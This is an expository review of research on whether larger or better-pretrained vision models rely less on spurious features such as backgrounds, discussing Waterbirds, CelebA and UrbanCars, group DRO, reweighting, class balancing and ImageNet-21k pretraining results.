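# Whether larger pretrained vision models rely less on spurious features

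## What is a spurious feature, and how is reliance on one measured?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "waterbird", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors on many labelled images. The labels do not mark which part of the picture they refer to. If nearly every waterbird in the training images sits on water, a network can score well by detecting water, and the flaw shows only when the network is tested on waterbirds away from water.

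Water is in this case a spurious feature, meaning a cue that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. A core feature, such as the shape of a bird's bill, belongs to the thing being classified and stays valid when the surroundings change. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes how annotators apply this distinction to real photographs by looking at the image regions that drive a prediction and marking each one as part of the object's definition or as something that merely occurs alongside it. Spurious features also affect medical classifiers. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, cite classifiers that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and that did badly on untreated patients. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing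 the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, cite chest x-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of one hospital's scanner and failed at another hospital.

Practitioners now often start with a network pretrained on a large, general collection of images. Testing whether more parameters or better pretraining reduces reliance on spurious features requires images in which the core feature and the spurious feature indicate different labels.

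### Waterbirds

The most widely used set of such images is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, using the pixel-level outlines included in that collection, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places collection. They labeled seabirds (gulls, puffins, albatrosses) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

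A group is the set of images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so label and background together divide the images into four groups. A minority group is one that is rare in training and in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on another training method, lists the sizes of all four groups, which add up to the same total.

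| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | all right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | all right |

The last column is for a hypothetical rule that predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. Without using any pixels from the birds, the rule correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%, but it scores 0% on both minority groups.

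The test set splits each class evenly between the two scenes, so that the rare combinations are numerous enough to measure. The same rule would get exactly half of the test images right. But Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so a results table that follows their convention would still show 95.0% for the rule. A classifier can therefore reach 95% average accuracy on Waterbirds with no knowledge of birds.

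### Training objectives and scores

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training set and takes no notice of groups. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss (a number that grows as a prediction gets worse) and $n$ for the number of training images, it looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

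The 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1% of that sum, so a network can fail on all of them at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes what counts as success. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. This approach requires someone to record the group of every training image, which nobody has done for web-scale data.

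The usual score for either kind of training is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier $f$ does worst on:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where $D_g$ holds the test images of group $g$ and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The robustness gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with ERM and obtained 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, a gap of 37.3 points. Group DRO with a strong penalty on large parameter values reached 96.6% and 84.6%, a gap of 12.0 points. The penalty mattered because a network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss left in any group, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct.

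Their ResNet-50 was already pretrained, so the familiar 60% figure is a baseline for later and larger pretrained models. It does not show what happens without pretraining.

A small gap is no achievement in a classifier that is bad everywhere, so the gap needs the accuracies beside it. A related difficulty arises when models of very different quality enter one comparison. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, recall a pattern known as "accuracy on the line": across many models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones rise together, close to a straight line. A better model then gains on hard images simply because it gains on all images. Effective robustness removes that part. It is the accuracy on the hard images beyond what the model's accuracy on the easy images predicts:

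$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{hard}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{easy}}(f)\big),$$

with $\beta$ the line fitted to a set of reference models. Suppose the line runs through 80% easy and 60% hard, and through 90% easy and 72% hard. A model at 90% and 72% has improved on the hard images by 12 points and has an effective robustness of zero. A model at 80% and 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points, although it gets more of the hard images wrong. Whether scaling "helps" can depend on which of these numbers a researcher reports, and the second kind also shifts with the choice of reference models.

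### Why training settles on the easier cue

Correlation alone does not explain why a network would use the water, since the bird in Waterbirds predicts the label better than the scene does. The explanation also requires simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to fit the easiest predictive features first and to rely on them. Because of this bias, a feature's availability matters as well as how well it predicts the label. Availability is how easily a feature can be read from the input or from a network's representation. A lake fills much of the frame with one colour and texture, whereas telling a gull from a crow takes finer detail. Bell and colleagues manipulated availability directly and found that the spurious correlation accounted for less of the task's difficulty when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, and for more when they added noise to the birds. The training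 runs of Sagawa and colleagues also suggest a simplicity bias. After a single pass through the training images, their ERM network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the 95.0% and 0% of the background-only rule, while 300 passes brought the worst group to 60.0%. The bias also appears with natural datasets. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, recognise some classes mainly by a few dominant spatial frequencies, a crude property of the image's texture, at the expense of features that carry the meaning of the class.

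### CelebA and UrbanCars

Two other datasets are often used alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from darker hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Its 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 dark-haired women and 66,874 dark-haired men. Being male is strong evidence against blond hair, but most of the women are dark-haired too, so being female is only weak evidence for it. A classifier given only the gender would therefore do best by always answering "not blond", which is right for 85% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy for ERM. The test set contains only 180 blond men, and the standard deviation they report for a similar ERM score is 3.7 points, so a difference of a few points on CelebA is weak evidence that one model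 is better than another.

UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a second object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted a car onto the centre of a street or country scene and placed another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The task is to classify the car as an urban type (a sedan, a hatchback) or a country type (a pickup, a van). The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of one another. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 training images listed in the supplement, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023).

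Two labels, two backgrounds and two objects make eight groups. Worst-group accuracy tends to come from the groups where both the background and the object are misleading, and it cannot show which cue caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. For a ResNet-50 trained with ERM, the drops were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. The last drop is far larger than the sum of the other two because the network is usually right when at least one cue matches the car, but is right only 28.4% of the time when neither does. A dataset with a single spurious feature could not have shown this effect. The test set has only 500 images, about 62 per group, so the group accuracies are noisy and the lowest of the eight will tend to be below the true worst-group accuracy.

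### Three ways to use a pretrained model

A claim that a model relies on backgrounds is incomplete without a description of how the model was set up for the task. Full fine-tuning continues training on the new task and updates every parameter, so biased task data can change the whole network, including features that were sound before. A linear probe keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features. That classifier still learns its weights from the biased data, so it may rely on the background even when the features also describe the bird.

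Zero-shot classification uses no training data from the task. It needs a model such as CLIP, which is the name of both a training method and the models it produces. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures from the web. The networks turn each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, a point in a shared embedding space, and training places each picture close to its own caption. To classify a new picture, the user writes a short description of each class and picks the one closest to the picture in that space. The 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set has no influence on the result, because the model never saw that set. *SpurLens* (2025) notes that Waterbirds was designed to test models trained on its own skewed data, so when a multimodal language model (one that answers written questions about images) fails on it without such training,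 the failure must come from correlations learned elsewhere. The models that *SpurLens* examined did fail in this way. Finding such correlations requires differently designed tests, such as CounterAnimal, a set of natural animal photographs made with CLIP in mind.

In zero-shot tests, the wording of the prompt can affect how much a model appears to rely on a spurious feature. Sarridis and colleagues write "jeep" or "pickup" instead of "country car" in their UrbanCars descriptions, since "country" could match the scenery. "Waterbird" has the same problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) goes further and instructs Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, to ignore the background, which can't be done with a linear probe.

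A model's measured reliance on a spurious feature can depend on whether it is used with a linear probe or fine-tuned. In ImageNet's training photographs, many pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues stamped a similar watermark on test images and measured how much more often models then recognised true cartons, with a larger rise meaning more reliance on the watermark. For one large network pretrained on 3.6 billion images, the rise was 8 points with a linear probe and 18 points after fine-tuning. Yet the watermark reduced accuracy across all 1,000 classes by less in the fine-tuned version, 3.1 points against 4.9 with the linear probe. With 50 test images of cartons, the ten-point difference amounts to five photographs, which is too few to conclude that fine-tuning is generally worse. The difference is still reason enough not to mix scores from different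 modes in one trend line.

### Three meanings of a "larger" or "better" model

"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, and "better" often refers to filtering, which removes poor or mismatched images and captions from the data. Parameter count, data quantity and filtering can vary separately. Sarridis and colleagues compare 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. Some of the training sets come in unfiltered and filtered versions of matched size, so the effect of filtering can be studied separately from that of data quantity.

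Published models usually differ in more than one way. Two of the CLIP models in the watermark experiment were trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, but the larger model used two billion images and the smaller one 400 million. Any difference in their scores could be due to parameter count, data or both, so a finding about "scale" based on such pairs is weak evidence about the effect of either one.

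### Low scores with other causes

A classifier can have poor worst-group accuracy without using the spurious feature at all. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier recognises 99% of landbirds and 70% of waterbirds, whatever the background. Its average accuracy, weighted in the usual way, is 92.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 70%, a robustness gap of 22.3 points that could be mistaken for background reliance. The cause might instead be that some waterbirds are hard to recognise, or that the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier predicts "waterbird", is too high. Landbirds make up 76.8% of the training images, so training for average accuracy favours a high threshold, and lowering it could raise worst-group accuracy without changing the features. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* identifies this class imbalance as a flaw of Waterbirds that UrbanCars avoids, though it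 mistakenly says that waterbirds are the larger class.

Small groups add a complication because a network can fit their training images without learning much that applies to new ones. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues that scored 60.0% on the worst test group had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land that made up the smallest group. Even in a group DRO network with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest.

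Bell and colleagues test whether a spurious correlation is what makes a dataset difficult. They train one network with ERM and another that gives rare groups more weight, then compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst group. K, the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, is high when the spurious correlation is the main source of difficulty. It is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. On NICO++, another benchmark for the same purpose, the best method compared reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%, but K is −0.47. Giving more weight to rare groups did not help there, so most of the difficulty must come from something else. These values are for a ResNet-50, and the same background could be easier or harder for a different network to use.

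For a single model, the most direct remedy is to compare accuracy between groups that share a label. Waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land belong to the same class, and the model applies the same threshold to both, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects the background. For the imaginary classifier above, that difference is zero. For the network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass, the group shares and reported averages imply a difference of at least 70 points between the worst group and birds of the same class on their usual background. The comparison is less clean in CelebA because its images, unlike those in Waterbirds, were not made by combining separate photos, so portraits of blond men may differ from portraits of blond women in more than gender.

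## Does adding parameters help when a network learns from a biased dataset?

Adding parameters lowers worst-group accuracy in some experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA and raises it in others. Most of the variation in these results comes from how the researchers weighted the training images, whether they started from a pretrained network, and which part of the model they enlarged.

### Larger models with extra weight on rare groups

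The best-known negative result concerns overparameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to classify every training image correctly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size with a reweighted loss, in which each image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

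$$\hat w_{\text{rw}}=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of training images in the same group as image $i$. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land, and the four groups contribute equally to the total. Like group DRO, this method needs group labels.

For CelebA, they trained a ResNet10, a small ten-layer network, and varied its width (the number of parallel channels in each layer) from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, multiplied the resulting features by a fixed random matrix, set negative values to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Model size for Waterbirds means the number of these random features, which they varied from 1 to 10,000.

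| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Widths that fit every training image | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Sizes that fit every training image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy rose with model size on both datasets, so anyone looking only at the average would have chosen the larger model. But the large models did worst on the smallest group in each dataset, blond men in one and waterbirds on land in the other, even though they classified every training image in those groups correctly. They had memorised these images by fitting details that do not recur in new images of the same kind.

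*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that Waterbirds training images in the most affected group were about ten times more vulnerable to privacy leakage than images in an unaffected group. Memorisation would naturally explain this, since a network tends to respond differently to an image it has memorised than to a new one.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be the cheaper solution

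A large model could in principle learn whatever the small model learned and memorise the remaining errors. Sagawa and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training leads elsewhere. Each "image" in it has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$. In the majority groups $a=y$, and in the minority groups $a=-y$. The classifier receives three kinds of input:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\right).$$

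The core input is a noisy copy of the label, and the spurious input is a noisy copy of the attribute. The $N$ noise inputs carry no information about either. $N$ stands for model size. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$.

The noise inputs make memorisation possible. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two images are almost perpendicular. Adding $\alpha_i$ times the noise vector of image $i$ to the classifier's weights therefore shifts that image's score by about $\alpha_i\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ but barely changes the scores of all other images, including test images. It also increases the squared norm (length) of the weight vector by about $\alpha_i^2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

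That price matters because many weight vectors classify the whole training set correctly, and training has to end at one of them. With the logistic loss and no penalty on the weights, gradient descent moves ever closer in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_w\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

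Group weights do not appear in this problem. Every image must meet its constraint whatever its weight in the loss, so reweighting does not affect the solution once a model can fit every image.

It remains to compare the norms of two extreme solutions. A classifier that relies on the spurious input fits the majority groups with one moderate weight and has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ exceptions. A classifier that relies on the core input has to correct a fixed fraction of all $n$ images, because the core input is noisy in every group. With positive constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$, Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

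$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|_2^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|_2^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The left bound, which is for the best spurious solution, grows with the number of exceptions, while the right bound grows with the size of the whole dataset.

As an invented example, suppose that 150 of 3,000 images, or 5%, are exceptions. The spurious input has no noise, the core noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise vectors are perpendicular with a length of 1. A spurious weight of 1 gives every majority image a score of 1 on the correct side. Each exception starts at $-1$ and needs a shift of 2, which adds 4 to the squared norm, so the total is $1+150\times4=601$. The core solution needs a squared norm of about 1,390 even with the best choice of core weight, because about two thirds of the images then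 fall short of the margin and need some correction. Training therefore favours the spurious input. If half of the images were exceptions, the same spurious solution would have a squared norm of 6,001, far more than the core solution, and training would favour the core input.

A small model without noise inputs cannot memorise. If it relies on the spurious input, it misclassifies the minority groups, which weigh as much as the majority groups in the reweighted loss, so it has to use the core input. The full theorem covers classifiers that mix both inputs. For a sufficiently large $N$, a very informative spurious input and at most one exception in 2,001 images, worst-group accuracy is at most 1/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise inputs, reweighted training and unlimited data, worst-group accuracy is above 3/4.

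One exception in 2,001 is a far lower rate than the 5% in Waterbirds, but simulations with a related model showed the same effect when 10% of examples were exceptions. Small models reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while very large ones levelled off at about 45%. When the researchers replaced the spurious input with pure noise, or made the groups equal in size, an overparameterised model performed best.

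By the same argument, if reweighting becomes less effective in large models, discarding majority images should still work, because it leaves fewer images for the core solution to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training images. Larger models then did better both on the worst group and on average. An overparameterised network reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst CelebA group and 88.9% on average, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. A strong penalty on large weights also helped large reweighted models, as it did with group DRO. With that penalty, larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds, but a small model was still best on CelebA.

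The claim that gradient descent leads to the maximum-margin classifier is the weakest part of the account when applied to real networks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layers of networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets and found that these layers approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. The smallest margin in the training data also predicted group accuracy poorly. The toy model is stronger evidence that a preference for little memorisation can produce the effect than that real networks reach the maximum-margin solution.

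The explanation from Sagawa and colleagues also rests on a questionable description of the data. In their model, the network relies on the spurious input because it is less noisy than the core input, but in Waterbirds the bird predicts the label better than the background does. The noise therefore has to represent how much harder the bird is to extract from the image. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold and suggest an alternative in which the core feature is accurate but needs a more complex classifier.

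### Larger pretrained networks under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues studied the effect of model size when the groups are unknown, so they trained every model with ERM. They varied depth using ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and VGG, an older convolutional design, and varied width using ResNet18 and MobileNet, a design for small devices. They also trained BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another and negation words are the spurious feature. They compared pretrained ResNets and BERT models with versions trained from scratch, and repeated the runs on reshuffled data.

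On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with the size of the pretrained networks. Going from ResNet18 to ResNet152 reduced worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy) by "approximately 18.39%", which could mean percentage points or a fraction of the smaller network's error. If ResNet18's error were 60%, ResNet152's would be about 42% on the first reading and 49% on the second, both still high. On CelebA, size made little difference, either for hair colour or for a second task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious feature. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor worsened with size on any of the datasets.

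These findings are compatible with the harm that Sagawa and colleagues observed. Their small models did well only because reweighting gave the minority groups more influence on training. Small models trained with ERM lack this advantage, so adding parameters can't remove it. When the same researchers used ERM, worst-group accuracy stayed below 50% on CelebA at every width and was about 56% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure is close to the 57.6% of their best large reweighted model, as expected if reweighting stops mattering once a model fits every image.

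The experiments also differed in what they enlarged. Adding random features computed from a frozen ResNet-18 makes memorisation easier but gives the classifier no new information about the bird. Pham and colleagues repeated this experiment with ERM, and worst-group error stayed around 50% beyond about 1,000 random features. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 changes the underlying features. If the larger network represents birds more clearly, the toy model's core noise goes down. In the numerical example above, halving the standard deviation of that noise reduces the squared norm of the core solution from about 1,390 to about 230, well below the 601 of the spurious solution. The classifier would then favour the bird even though it could easily memorise the exceptions.

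That explanation is a hypothesis, because Pham and colleagues did not measure how clearly each network represented the bird. It fits their finding that extra size helped on Waterbirds only after pretraining. Their comparison also does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because a larger pretrained network has different features as well as more capacity.

Training with group labels improved worst-group accuracy more than increasing model size did. For Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues compare their own ERM result of 39.5% worst-group accuracy with the 84.6% that group DRO reached in the 2019 Waterbirds paper, where the ERM network scored 60.0%. Two ERM baselines on the same dataset can therefore differ by 20 points, about as much as the most generous estimate of the gain from ResNet18 to ResNet152, so trends within one paper are safer evidence about size than comparisons between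 papers.

### Class balancing changes the effect of size

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving the classes equal influence changes the effect of model size. This requires only class labels, which every supervised dataset has, and not group labels, which are rare. They fine-tuned six versions of ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent convolutional design, with 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. All six were pretrained on the same version of ImageNet, so the amount of pretraining data did not vary with model size. They trained each network without early stopping, using three random seeds.

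LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing the classes. Subsetting discards images from the larger class until both classes are equal. Upsampling keeps all images but draws those of the smaller class more often, while upweighting keeps all images and multiplies the loss on those of the smaller class. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, and with both, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the 1,387 blond men, whose images are drawn far more often or given far more weight. They trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, and well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse.

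Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, reports that balancing the groups by upsampling or upweighting also led to a sharp drop on CelebA with a pretrained ResNet-50. This is close to what the memorisation argument predicts, since extra weight on images the network has already fitted barely changes the solution.

Subsetting did well on CelebA because it keeps every blond man while removing most of the dark-haired people, which raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did badly on Waterbirds because the larger class, landbirds, includes a minority group of 184 birds on water. Reducing the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 leaves only about 56 birds in that group.

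LaBonte and colleagues therefore propose a mixture, which discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. On Waterbirds, the best version first reduced the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds to 2:1 and reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA, subsetting alone was still best, at 74.1%. Choosing between the methods did not require group labels on either dataset, because worst-class accuracy and worst-group accuracy selected the same method.

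Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks had higher worst-group accuracy when the balancing method suited the dataset. Zhang, also an author of the 2024 paper, reports that on Waterbirds with mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% with 3.4 million parameters and 81.1% with 88 million. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as networks grew, even though average accuracy kept rising. LaBonte and colleagues also report a gain of up to 40% from size, but this appears to come from the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where no model fitted the whole training set.

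On Waterbirds and CelebA, performance kept improving well beyond the size at which the networks fitted every training image, so fitting every image is not harmful in itself. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the balance between spurious and core information may be more favourable in these datasets than in the toy model, but they leave a full explanation open. A network whose pretrained features describe the object clearly would have that more favourable balance.

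LaBonte and colleagues also reran the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. Larger networks now gained more on Waterbirds, whether the whole network or only the last layer was trained. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size, whereas the ConvNeXt-V2 networks had improved with size on that dataset. But the claim by LaBonte and colleagues that size helps "only in conjunction" with class balancing is too strong, because Pham and colleagues found a steady gain on Waterbirds without it. The two groups used different optimisers and learning rates, and the CelebA results show that the choice of network matters too.

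Class balancing moves the decision threshold, and the main worst-group accuracies don't show how much of the gain comes from that shift rather than from less reliance on the background.

The 2025 work by Zhang and by Hill and colleagues does not independently settle the question. Both come from the same research group at Georgia Tech. Zhang's thesis draws largely on the 2024 experiments, and Hill and colleagues used only ResNet-50 for their main image comparisons.

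### Do minority groups have more scattered features?

Accuracy differences between groups remain even after class balancing, and LaBonte and colleagues looked for a cause in the features just before the final layer. For each group they computed the covariance matrix of these features, which describes how widely the images spread around the group's average. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. Within each class $y$ they then compared the minority group with the majority group:

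$$\rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group of class } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group of class } y)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the minority group's features are more scattered, which could make it harder for one linear boundary to classify them all correctly. The ratio was at least 1 for both classes of Waterbirds and CelebA in every run but one. The class with the higher ratio also had the larger accuracy difference between its groups in two of three runs on Waterbirds and all three on CelebA. Agreement in five of six runs is modest evidence because each dataset has only two classes. Part of the spread may also be a statistical artefact, since 56 images are few for estimating a covariance matrix with hundreds of dimensions, and small samples tend to inflate the largest eigenvalue.

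Zhang writes that this imbalance becomes more pronounced in larger models. But the plotted measurements come from only one network size per dataset (for the images, a ConvNeXt-V2 with 15 million parameters), so they cannot show how the scatter changes with size or whether it explains the gains from larger networks.

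## Does pretraining on more images help on Waterbirds and similar tests?

Pretraining the same network design on more images raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by roughly 10 to 45 percentage points. On CelebA the gains are smaller, and some networks get worse. Larger pretraining sets also reduce reliance on ImageNet's spurious features, but much of that reliance remains. The Waterbirds gains are hard to interpret because networks already learn to recognise many kinds of bird during pretraining.

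### Fine-tuning after ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, used two pretraining sets and two network designs. ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k has 12.8 million in about 21,000. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small square patches and combines information from all of them through self-attention. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. Their layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the image.

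They fine-tuned every network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured worst-group accuracy. To measure consistency, they pasted the same bird onto a water scene and a land scene and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Worst group, ImageNet-1k | Worst group, ImageNet-21k | Consistency, ImageNet-1k | Consistency, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
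| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% | 71.9% | 93.9% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 93.3% |
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 77.6% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 92.2% |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% | 78.7% | 88.9% |

Every network did better after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The base transformer, ViT-B/16, gained 44.7 points and reached 89.3% without group labels in training. The BiT networks gained between 11.6 and 20.2 points.

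After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the transformers did worse than the convolutional networks and scored below 50% on the worst group, which is worse than guessing. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture. A convolutional network is built to favor local patterns and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. A transformer has to learn such regularities from data, and with little pretraining it may fit the spurious correlations of the new task instead.

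The BiT results are the safer estimate of the larger dataset's effect. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k are DeiT models, which have the same architecture as ViT but were pretrained with different data augmentation (random changes to the training images). That difference could account for some of the 44.7 points. Even for BiT, the larger dataset has both more images and more classes, so the gain could come from either.

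Consistency measures background reliance more directly than worst-group accuracy, because the bird and its class stay the same while the scene changes. It also rose for all six networks. But after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 beat the largest BiT network by 8.8 points on worst-group accuracy and by only 1.0 point on consistency. The BiT network may be worse at recognising some waterbirds on any background, or it may rely on the background mainly for waterbirds, which make up less than a quarter of the birds and so have little influence on overall consistency.

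The absolute consistency figures are probably somewhat too high, because the evaluation seems to have included birds that the networks had been fine-tuned on. It used 11,788 pairs, exactly the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined.

The pattern was weaker on CelebA. Ghosal and colleagues used grey hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature, and 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set were men. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy by 6.0 points for the base transformer, 4.4 for the small one and 1.5 for the largest BiT network. It lowered accuracy on that group by 1.1 points for the tiny transformer, 0.4 for BiT R101x1 and 3.2 for BiT R50x1. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs. All six networks had less room to improve because they had already scored at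 least 85% after ImageNet-1k. The training set contained 802 grey-haired women, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land.

### Learning from a few exceptions

Ghosal and colleagues argue that better-pretrained networks generalise better from the minority images. All the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k except the tiny transformer classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, yet their worst-group test accuracies ranged from 75.1% to 89.3%. Memorising the minority images does not help a network classify new photographs, so the networks with higher test accuracy must have learned more from those images that applies to new ones.

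To test this explanation, they removed some of the waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning data. Worst-group accuracy fell for both the small transformer and BiT R50x1. It fell further for BiT, almost to chance when 90% of those images were removed and only five or six were left. The pretrained features alone therefore did not stop the networks from relying on the background, and the networks also needed examples in which the background was misleading.

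Training time also affected accuracy. In the small transformer, average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes through the training images, but accuracy on the minority images kept improving until about 50. This complicates the comparison between designs, because Ghosal and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for 2,000 steps and the BiT networks for 500, which at 512 images per step is about 214 passes and 53 passes.

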